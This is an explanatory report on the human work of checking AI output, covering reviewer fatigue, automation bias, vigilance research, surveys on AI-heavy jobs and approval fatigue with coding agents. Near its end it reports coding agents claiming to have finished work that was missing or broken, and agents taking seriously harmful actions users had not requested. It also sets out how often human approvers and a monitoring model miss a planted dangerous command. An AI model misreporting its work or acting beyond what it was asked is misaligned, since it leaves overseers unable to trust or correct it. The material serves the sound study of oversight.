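# Keeping staff calm and able to judge AI output: workplace practices and the evidence for them

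## What checking AI output involves and why it tires people

Human oversight of AI means directing, watching and checking an AI system, and overruling it where needed. An employee who accepts, changes or rejects its output is a reviewer, whatever their job title. Some output comes as single drafts, such as a letter or a summary. Some comes from AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, without a person specifying each step. People still do much of the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

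Software developers took up agents early, and researchers have observed them closely at work in several studies. The developer in this example is invented, but most of her day is based on what real developers have told interviewers. She starts at nine with four AI drafts from the evening before: two replies to customers, a meeting summary and a page of documentation. She reads each against the original messages and corrects a date. Then she gives an agent its first coding task. She writes down what it should change and which files it must leave alone, reads the agent's plan, asks for a different approach to one step and starts the run. The run takes less than a minute, but she needs twenty minutes to read the result because the change touches six files and she wrote none of the new code. She finds a fault, asks for a fix and then has to read all six files again, since the fix may have altered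 something else.

During the next run, requests for permission to install a package or delete a folder appear on her screen, and she approves them while answering a colleague. People who have to approve many such requests pay less attention to each one, a decline that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses as approval fatigue. After lunch, a second agent works on a prototype for twenty minutes. She tries out the result without reading any of the code. By four o'clock she has typed very little but made dozens of small decisions, nearly all of them approvals.

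### Four forms of oversight work

Reading finished output is only part of the work of checking AI. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight work.

They call the earliest *a priori control*, which means setting limits before the agent has a task. A developer might list the things an agent may never delete, forbid certain code libraries, or keep a standing file of instructions about the project. Some of the developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, whatever they had configured.

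Next is *co-planning*, in which the developer and agent draft a plan together and divide the job into pieces small enough to test one at a time. Sometimes the developer writes the crucial lines of code as a pattern for the agent to follow. Developers do this work early to reduce review later. The hard part is judging how much to spell out, because the developer may omit a requirement that would be obvious to a colleague and often discovers the omission only from the result.

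*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's log of actions, or its written reasoning, while it works and stopping it if it strays. The developers rarely did this. Those who did mostly glanced at the log or reasoning, or relied on indirect signs such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small. On production software, an agent typically finished within a minute, which left little to watch.

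The form the developers talked about most was *post hoc review*, reading and correcting finished output. They reviewed more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his knowing how it worked. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration whose design did not matter.

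Dhanorkar and her colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found that developers used four shortcuts: they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and, in unfamiliar territory, trusted the agent because they had little else to go on. One developer went through every line of a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, found that they "looked legit", and shipped it. The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, which seems fair. But the shortcuts work worst when the plan, the tests and the summary all look right and the work is wrong.

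Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The interviews are good evidence that these kinds of work exist, but much weaker evidence of how common each one is. Nearly all the tasks the developers described were short, so the finding about live monitoring may not apply to agents that run for hours.

### Cognitive load, mental fatigue and burnout

People who call this work tiring may mean different things. *Cognitive load* is how much of a person's limited attention and working memory a task takes up while they do it. Working memory holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. A reviewer may need to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, its latest step and the requirement that step should meet.

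Mental load can rise without the person noticing. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 novice computer science students read six pieces of code, three with a chatbot available and three without. Every few seconds a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button on feeling it. People respond more slowly when a task occupies more of their attention. The students responded 12.7% more slowly when reading with the chatbot than without it, and were still 6.9% slower in the quiz after each reading, when the chatbot was no longer available. Yet neither their own ratings of their workload nor their quiz scores differed reliably between the conditions. The study was small, tested only beginners, and measured load over a few minutes rather than exhaustion. Still, it gives a reason to be careful about relying on people's own ratings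 of how hard a task was.

*Mental fatigue* is a short-term loss of the ability to concentrate and decide after sustained effort, and rest relieves it. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* describes it as building up gradually with time spent on a task that is both tedious and demanding. An afternoon of moderate load may therefore cause fatigue even if five minutes of very high load does not.

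*Burnout* is lasting exhaustion and detachment from work that builds up over months and doesn't go away after an evening off. It does not always rise and fall with fatigue. The blog post *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* quotes research in which people who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores but not lower mental fatigue scores.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also make mistakes when they aren't tired. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers two kinds of error, and there is a clear medical example of each.

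A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and in 10%, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines using software meant to warn them of mistakes. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to flag a real mistake, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no such software. The software was an older, rule-based system, so the figures do not transfer to today's AI. However,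 participants seem to have examined the information less carefully than the control group, which had the same information, and this probably happens with today's AI too.

Researchers call it *overreliance* when people accept wrong AI advice, whatever the cause, and *underreliance* when they reject advice that is right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors, and so more likely to overrely on it, when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

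### Why checking can be harder than doing

Judging a piece of work often takes less effort than producing it. A reviewer can read a one-line suggestion at a glance, and one developer told Dhanorkar and her colleagues that test results were much easier to go through than code. Longer work is harder to check, and the difficulty increases in steps.

A reviewer has to reconstruct reasoning that someone else built. Someone who writes a report knows why each figure is there and which alternatives were dropped, but a reviewer has only the finished text. One developer told Dhanorkar's team that her understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level", and that changing something like a font size had taken her quite a bit of time. Another compared it to reading someone else's handwriting.

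The reviewer then has to keep in mind both their own understanding of the problem and the AI's version of it, and decide how far to trust the AI's. White and her colleagues regard this as a second task and think it explains the slower button presses. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, adds that AI tools tend to offer several plausible-looking options, so each task involves more small decisions and more switching between asking and judging. Garousi's evidence is thin, since seven of the eight sources are practitioners' blogs and posts, but it is consistent with what the developers said. Accountability adds to the effort. A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) went through results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it".

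Even a willing reviewer has to know where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers arranged for the agent's code to contain a defect that broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

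People did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain the other 43. In 40 cases they tested a risk related to the actual requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 they understood what the evidence meant. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, and neither did a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it at once, because the balance should be zero. Thinking of that test takes much the same knowledge as writing the program.

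Fluent output also gives little cause for suspicion. Careless human work tends to show signs such as an unfinished sentence or a muddled layout, but an AI system can produce a wrong answer in the same clean prose as a right one. Mitchell and her colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In the programming experiment, participants who missed the defect rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. However, the defects were planted, the tasks were artificial, and the difficulty varied widely, with the share of people who fixed the defect ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

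Over time, reviewers may lose their skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and her colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

### Rare errors and the vigilance decrement

Most AI output that reaches a reviewer may be fine, and that makes the bad items harder to catch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun. They showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Such rows made up 2% to 36% of the total, depending on the condition, and people caught a smaller share of them when they were rarer.

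People also detect less the longer they watch, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth, who had studied radar operators during the Second World War, published the first major laboratory work on it in 1948. His subjects watched a clock hand and responded when it made an occasional odd jump. Their performance had clearly dropped after the first half hour, and urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models*, later work usually finds that the drop occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detected targets over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

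A person can miss a target for two reasons, and signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates them. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell a target from everything else. The *criterion* is how strong the evidence has to be before he or she reports one. In the simplest version,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where d′ is sensitivity, H is the share of targets that the person reports, F is the share of harmless items that the person reports by mistake, and z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of the wrong drafts and 16% of the right ones. Then d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2. An hour later the same reviewer flags 69% of the wrong drafts and 7% of the right ones, and d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2. The reviewer can tell good from bad as well as before, but now lets more doubtful cases through.

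In the research that Klein and Feltmate review, this growing reluctance to report targets is a more consistent finding than a loss of sensitivity, which is disputed. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Critics answered that people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the rate has no room to fall, so a growing reluctance to report can look like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate take this criticism seriously but don't think it explains every such result. One explanation for the reluctance is that people start out expecting more targets than there are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Similarly, a reviewer who has just approved thirty sound drafts in a row has learned to expect few errors.

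Why attention fades is also unsettled. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes two groups of theories, one holding that sustained monitoring uses up mental resources and the other that it is so dull that the mind wanders. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* notes that supporters of the first view call monitoring stressful as well as demanding. That view would explain why some people feel drained after a day when they seem to have only read.

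These findings don't establish a time limit for office work. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* points out that laboratory sessions usually last 30 to 60 minutes, that many of the tasks are boring and undemanding, and that it is uncertain how far the results apply to an office. Someone reviewing a contract sets their own pace, can turn back a page, and has more to think about than someone watching a clock hand. The effect probably runs in the same direction in office work, but its timing may differ.

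### What "calm" and "grounded" look like

"Calm" and "grounded" are most useful as descriptions of reviewers' behaviour, because a team needs signs it can observe and the more obvious ones are poor. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, neither heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch nor people's confidence separated those who fixed a defect from those who missed it. The researchers therefore distinguish *perceived oversight* (how carefully people think they checked), *behavioural oversight* (what they can be seen to do) and *effective oversight* (whether they found and fixed the error).

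A calm reviewer stops to read before deciding, spends longer on hard cases than on easy ones, does not speed up because the queue has grown, and can leave a case open or send it back. The same experiment offers some support for this. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time the repair took. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it, which fits with pausing to read and think.

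A grounded reviewer bases the verdict on something other than the AI's own account of its work. Asked about a case, he or she can name what might have been wrong with it, point to the check that would have shown it, and explain the decision to a colleague without reading out the AI's summary. (*Human grounding* is a related term for a practice: protected time for talk and shared reflection with colleagues, so that people do not work only with AI tools.)

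People's ratings of how thoroughly they checked are somewhat useful, but only when each person's ratings are compared with their own ratings on other tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

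## Whether AI-heavy work overloads people

Checking AI output can take effort that people do not notice, and an afternoon of it can tire them. The best-known studies seem to disagree about whether a whole job built around AI overloads people. A consultancy's survey links supervising AI to mental fatigue, and in a software vendor's logs, time spent on email doubled after people started using AI. But in a randomised trial with more than 7,000 office workers, an AI assistant cut the time they spent on email. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured and what the AI was doing.

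### The Boston Consulting Group survey

In January 2026 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Julie Bedard and colleagues published the results that March in Harvard Business Review as *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of the respondents who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The researchers call this "brain fry". People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

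The 14% doesn't show how many people are fatigued on a given day, because the question asked about any past experience. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their own fatigue, and they may have misjudged it, since the students tested by White and colleagues did not notice the extra load of working with a chatbot.

ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* says that people whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose jobs involved little. Oversight was the most tiring kind of AI use in the survey. The other main predictor of brain fry was feeling that AI had increased one's workload. Bedard and her colleagues argue that the two together make employees responsible for more outcomes, from more tools, in the same amount of time.

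The survey also links brain fry to mistakes. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* reports that people with brain fry scored 11% higher on minor errors, 39% higher on major errors and 33% higher on decision fatigue. Among them, 34% were actively intending to quit, against 25% of the others. But the error scores are unchecked self-reports, and someone having a bad month may report more fatigue, more mistakes and a stronger wish to leave, whether or not AI contributed. One result suggests that this matters, because mental fatigue was 28% lower among employees who felt that their organisation valued work-life balance, more than twice the gap between high and low oversight. Either general working conditions matter more than oversight, or contented people give more positive answers to every question, and a single survey cannot show which explanation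 is right.

The survey evidence is too weak to justify a rule about how many AI tools people should use, although newspapers and blogs gave a lot of attention to a supposed limit of three. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that AI had made them more productive. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the averages as 3.3 for people using one tool, 3.8 for two, 4.1 for three and 3.7 for four or more. People using four or more tools therefore still gave a higher average rating than people using one, although Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that productivity "plummeted" after the third tool. Respondents had chosen their tools or had jobs that called for them, so the lower rating for four or more may reflect the kind of work they did.

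Burnout scores were 15% lower among people who used AI to replace routine tasks, but mental fatigue was not. (Axios reports that replacing such tasks can also reduce brain fry, which does not match the other accounts.) According to the researchers, this is because burnout questionnaires mostly measure emotional and physical distress, whereas acute mental fatigue comes from pushing attention and working memory past their limits. Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, says that brain fry goes away when people take a break. If they are right, a team could do well on its annual burnout survey and still be too tired to review AI output properly late in the day.

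BCG sells advice to companies adopting AI, so it stands to gain if executives see AI fatigue as a problem that better management can fix. Its researchers cited a 2018 estimate by the research firm Gartner that a company with $5 billion in revenue loses $150 million a year to poor decisions. That estimate predates today's AI tools and does not measure the cost of brain fry. BCG is more careful in its own summary of the article, where it says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

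### The Berkeley study

To learn how extra work arises, which a survey can't show, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. They describe the ongoing research in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. From April to December 2025, they observed work on site two days a week, followed the company's internal communication channels and held more than 40 long interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

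People took on work that used to belong to others, with product managers and designers writing code and researchers doing engineering tasks. This made more work for the engineers, who had to review and correct their colleagues' AI-assisted code, coach them, and finish changes they had left half done. Much of this work reached the engineers through chat threads and quick conversations at a desk, so a manager who counted only formal code reviews would have missed it.

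Work also spread into breaks. Employees sent prompts over lunch, during meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working. Some people realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

Third, people did more things at once. They wrote code by hand while an AI system produced another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived old tasks because the AI could do them in the background. They had to check on this work from time to time, so they kept switching their attention and had a growing number of unfinished tasks.

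Ye and Ranganathan think these changes reinforce one another. Faster work raises expectations of speed, people rely more on AI to meet them, and that reliance widens what they try to do. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more." In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said she was most surprised that people described single moments so differently from their work as a whole. They felt momentum while prompting and experimenting, but looking back, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A manager who asks how things are going straight after a productive session may therefore hear a more positive answer than one who asks at the end of the week.

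This study is good evidence that work can intensify without anyone ordering it, and it gives a believable account of how. But it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers studied one technology company, had no similar company without AI for comparison, and relied partly on people's memories of how they used to work. They warn of burnout, poorer judgement and more errors, but give no measurements of these in the article.

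The researchers propose that companies adopt an *AI practice*, meaning shared norms for how people use AI, when they stop, and how far their work should expand. Its first part is *intentional pauses*, which are short, protected moments to reconsider before moving on. Before a major decision becomes final, a team might have to produce one counterargument and one explicit link to the organisation's goals. The second, *sequencing*, means controlling when work moves forward by batching non-urgent notifications, holding updates until a natural break, and protecting periods of focus from interruption. The third, *human grounding*, is the protected time with colleagues described earlier. Each part responds to a problem the researchers saw, but they did not test whether any of them works.

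### Two opposite results on email

ActivTrak sells software that records how employees use their computers. *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), a press release for the company's annual report, compares the activity of 10,584 users at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose 104%, on chat and messaging 145%, and on business management tools 94%. Time in every category of work rose by at least 27%. AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes the report's conclusion: "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads."

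The data don't clearly show that AI overloads people. If someone spent eight hours a day on these activities and each took at least 27% longer, their working day would grow by more than two hours. Yet across all 163,638 employees in the report, 80% of whom used AI, the working day shrank by nine minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. The share whom ActivTrak considers at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5% of employees, but weekend work rose by more than 40%. The press release gives no starting hours for the before-and-after figures, so email might have doubled from two hours a day or from ten minutes. It also doesn't compare the rise in email with any change among people who did not adopt AI over the same period.

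*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared workers with and without access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, meeting and document software. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers. The researchers gave a random half of them access to Copilot and tracked both halves for six months through the software's logs.

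On average, workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than they otherwise would have, from a starting level of 11.7 hours. That average includes the 10% who never opened Copilot and many who seldom did, so the researchers also estimated the effect on regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half of the weeks. They essentially divided the 1.3 hours by the share of workers who became regular users because they were offered access, which was a little over a third. This gave 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 is somewhat too high.

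Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before. They spent 0.8 fewer hours a week on email outside working hours and gained almost four hours in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. They did not spend less time in meetings or complete more documents, so there was little sign of the growth in responsibilities that the Berkeley researchers saw.

Both sets of results can be accurate, because people choose when to start using AI. Someone who has just taken over a large project may turn to a chatbot because the inbox is filling up, and ActivTrak's method would count the extra email as following AI adoption. With random assignment, promotions, deadlines and busy seasons should be about equally common among workers with and without Copilot, so they can't explain a difference between the two groups.

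The studies also cover different tools. In 2023 and 2024, Copilot mostly summarised meetings and email threads, answered questions about them, and drafted text for the user to send or discard. Checking a four-line draft takes little time, and the user would have had to write the reply anyway. ActivTrak's data run to the end of 2025 and cover many kinds of AI tools. A worker who supervises agents produces things that would not otherwise exist, and may need to explain and discuss each one with colleagues.

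The number of coworkers using AI may also affect how much email a worker receives. If nearly everyone in a company drafts with AI, each person may write faster but also have more to read. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference between workers with more and fewer Copilot-using coworkers, but few coworkers had the tool in either group. The median worker with Copilot had only one close coworker who also had it, and even in the group with more, only 37% of close coworkers did. The trial therefore doesn't rule out an increase in email once everyone has an assistant.

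Neither study measured mental effort. The Copilot logs recorded actions but not content, so a half hour spent correcting a chatbot without touching email would have counted as concentration time. The trial is much better evidence than the other study of how a writing assistant affects one person's email, but it can't show how supervising agents all day affects someone.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the findings. ActivTrak says in its press release that most companies lack reliable data on how AI is changing work, which it sells. Microsoft sells Copilot, its marketing team recruited the firms for the trial, and it employs three of the four researchers. Random assignment limits how much Microsoft's interest could have biased the result, though its researchers still chose what to measure.

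Academic work has already misreported some of these figures. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of workplace hazards from AI, describes ActivTrak's computer logs as "workers’ responses". It also reports that 14% of respondents to the BCG survey complained of headaches, brain fog, slowed decisions and buzzing, but the 14% figure is the share who answered yes to one question about fatigue.

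### Technostress and exhaustion

Researchers have studied similar complaints under the name *technostress*, a term from the 1980s for strain from failing to cope well with new technology. The usual framework has five parts: overload (pressure to work faster and longer), invasion (having to be reachable at all times), complexity (feeling that one lacks the skills), insecurity (fear of losing one's job to technology) and uncertainty (constant change in the tools).

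In *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace*, Högemann, Hein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals aged 26 to 35 about these five kinds of strain. Five felt overloaded, six did not, and four were neutral. Four of the five who worked in marketing, the field with the most brain fry in BCG's survey, disagreed that AI overloaded them. None of the 15 saw AI as a clear threat to their job. Participants described benefits, such as simpler work, motivation and enjoyment, but they also talked about the work of controlling and verifying AI output, which the standard framework leaves out. Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that questionnaires written before generative AI may not cover checking at all.

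Larger surveys find only a weak direct link between AI use and feeling bad. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *The impact of generative AI use on employees' psychological distress*, surveyed 424 employees in the Chinese city of Kunming. The correlation between using generative AI and distress was 0.087, so differences in use accounted for less than 1% of the differences in distress. There was a stronger indirect link through loneliness. People who used more AI tended to be lonelier at work, and lonelier people were more distressed. This link was about four times as strong as a similar one through fear of losing one's job. However, the researchers asked all the questions at one time, so lonely employees may turn to AI because they have nobody to ask.

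Following the same people for longer helps with part of this problem. In *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,109 Finnish workers in autumn 2024 and invited them to two more surveys over the following year. The last survey had 1,479 respondents. They measured emotional exhaustion with questions from the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Frequent AI use was not associated with exhaustion. People who felt competent with AI tended to be less exhausted, and people who often compared themselves with others tended to be more exhausted. Among people who often compared themselves with others, frequent AI use was associated with more exhaustion, but the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

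The Finnish result is evidence against the idea that using AI generally burns people out, at least over a year. It doesn't contradict BCG's finding on oversight, because the Finnish researchers asked how often people used AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for synonyms every day and someone who supervises five agents would both count as frequent users. The researchers also measured lasting exhaustion rather than tiredness at the end of a session.

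### Less work and harder checking

AI can lighten a job while making parts of it harder, and the clearest evidence comes from software developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents. In the survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload and 72% said that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Yet half of all respondents reported a lighter workload while also finding five or more parts of supervising agents very or extremely demanding. Developers most often said this about understanding code that was not their own (59%), keeping up with changes across several files, sessions or agents (58%), and working without being sure that the output was correct or complete (57%). Developers had reason to doubt the output, since 41% often found that an agent had reported finishing when parts of the work were missing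 or broken.

These answers are consistent. If an agent does three hours of typing and leaves one hour of close reading, the developer has less work, but the remaining hour is the demanding part. The problem comes when the developer or the employer fills the three free hours with more agent output to review. The day then loses its easy stretches and becomes all close reading, which is roughly what the Berkeley researchers describe.

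Few researchers have measured this load directly in ordinary work. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) makes this point about professional developers and cites one exception. In that study, Vella and Blincoe questioned developers over time and found that they generally thought AI assistants helped with cognitive load. Earlier results collected in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) are mixed. In some studies, developers had less load because the assistant saved them from leaving their editor to look things up. In another, novices showed signs of stress when they could not understand the AI's code.

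The best evidence here that AI help can itself add load is the experiment by White and colleagues, in which students responded more slowly to a vibration when reading code with a chatbot. Each student read code both with and without the chatbot, so differences in ability can't explain the result. The researchers also excluded moments when students were typing prompts, which could have slowed their responses because the button was on a finger. Students responded to slightly fewer of the vibrations with the chatbot as well, 93% instead of 97%. But half of them rarely or never used such tools, so part of the extra load may have come from unfamiliarity that would wear off.

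### Which kinds of AI use lighten the load

Medicine has the widest range of AI tools with measured effects on workload. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health care professionals. Most of the studies used versions of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate such things as the mental demand, time pressure and effort of a task. These are five of the results they collected:

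| What the AI did | Participants and design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote notes from conversations with patients | 238 physicians, randomised trial | Work exhaustion fell by 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| Helped with the message inbox | 162 physicians, before and after | Task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 |
| Supported decisions about treating children | 32 physicians, simulation | Mental demand was 6.34 with the tool and 11.8 without |
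| Looked for suspicious areas on prostate scans | 91 cases, before and after | Workload did not change significantly; reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes |
| Sent alerts about possible sepsis | 40 clinicians and nurses, mixed methods | Workload rose from 43 to 57 |

The scores come from different scales, so only the direction of change is comparable between rows. The first two tools took over writing that a doctor would otherwise have done, and the third helped with a decision the doctor had to make anyway. The prostate tool and the sepsis alerts gave people more to look at and left the original job in place. Whether a tool helps with existing work or adds to it probably explains the direction of change better than the type of technology does, since the tool for treating children and the sepsis alerts are both decision-support software.

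The evidence for note-taking AI is the strongest of these, but it comes mostly from volunteers who adopted the tools early, and few studies followed them for more than three months. Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies and found that doctors' odds of burnout were about half as high once they had the tool (an odds ratio of 0.47, where 1 means no difference). They also estimated that the true odds ratio in a new setting might be anywhere from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout at another hospital could fall sharply or rise.

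Doctors also tend to feel a larger benefit than the logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians who tried a note-taking tool reported saving hours a week, while the records system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the doctors estimated time outside clinic hours and the logs covered only heavy users. Burnout symptoms did not change significantly.

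It is also unclear how much checking these tools create. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, found lower workload scores but cautions that some of the work may have moved from writing notes to spotting subtle mistakes and omissions in them. Doctors could also report a lower workload because they had stopped checking the notes. None of the 21 studies in Gong's review measured the burden of checking with a validated questionnaire.

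Randomised trials therefore support the fairly narrow claim that using AI to draft, summarise or take notes can save users time or reduce their strain. The evidence linking heavy oversight to fatigue, and fatigue to errors or plans to quit, is only correlational. The link between oversight and fatigue fits the Berkeley observations and the developers' own ratings, and is plausible enough to act on. But none of these studies randomly assigned employees to supervise AI agents for months and then measured their fatigue or how many errors they missed.

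## Limiting how much each person has to review

Reviewers who have to approve too much of an AI system's work may catch fewer mistakes, because every approval draws on the same attention. Adding approvals after the system makes a serious mistake, though an obvious response, may therefore make review less effective. Most of the evidence for this comes from coding agents, which can prompt users for permission dozens of times a day, and from hospitals, where software has long interrupted doctors with warnings.

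### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. (Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.) Most requests are for routine commands that a careful person would approve too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but they may do so only because they prefer another approach, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how well people spot danger.

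A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

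The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a folder wouldn't have harmed them, and people may be more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may also be the ones who click fastest. The test is therefore strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests in these conditions, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the reason.

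Developers' accounts are consistent with fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which may be an underestimate because it relies on people admitting it. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, so people do save some attention for the requests that matter.

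Staff can review selectively only if they can tell which approval requests matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

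### Handing the approvals to another AI

Anthropic published its test to explain why it was making *auto mode* the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and allows or blocks them. The second model blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers were given. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having them also review the commands it allowed would have raised the total blocked to 943.

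Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, because it sells Claude Code and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also reports that auto mode did better than manual approval in real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But people doing riskier work may have chosen manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

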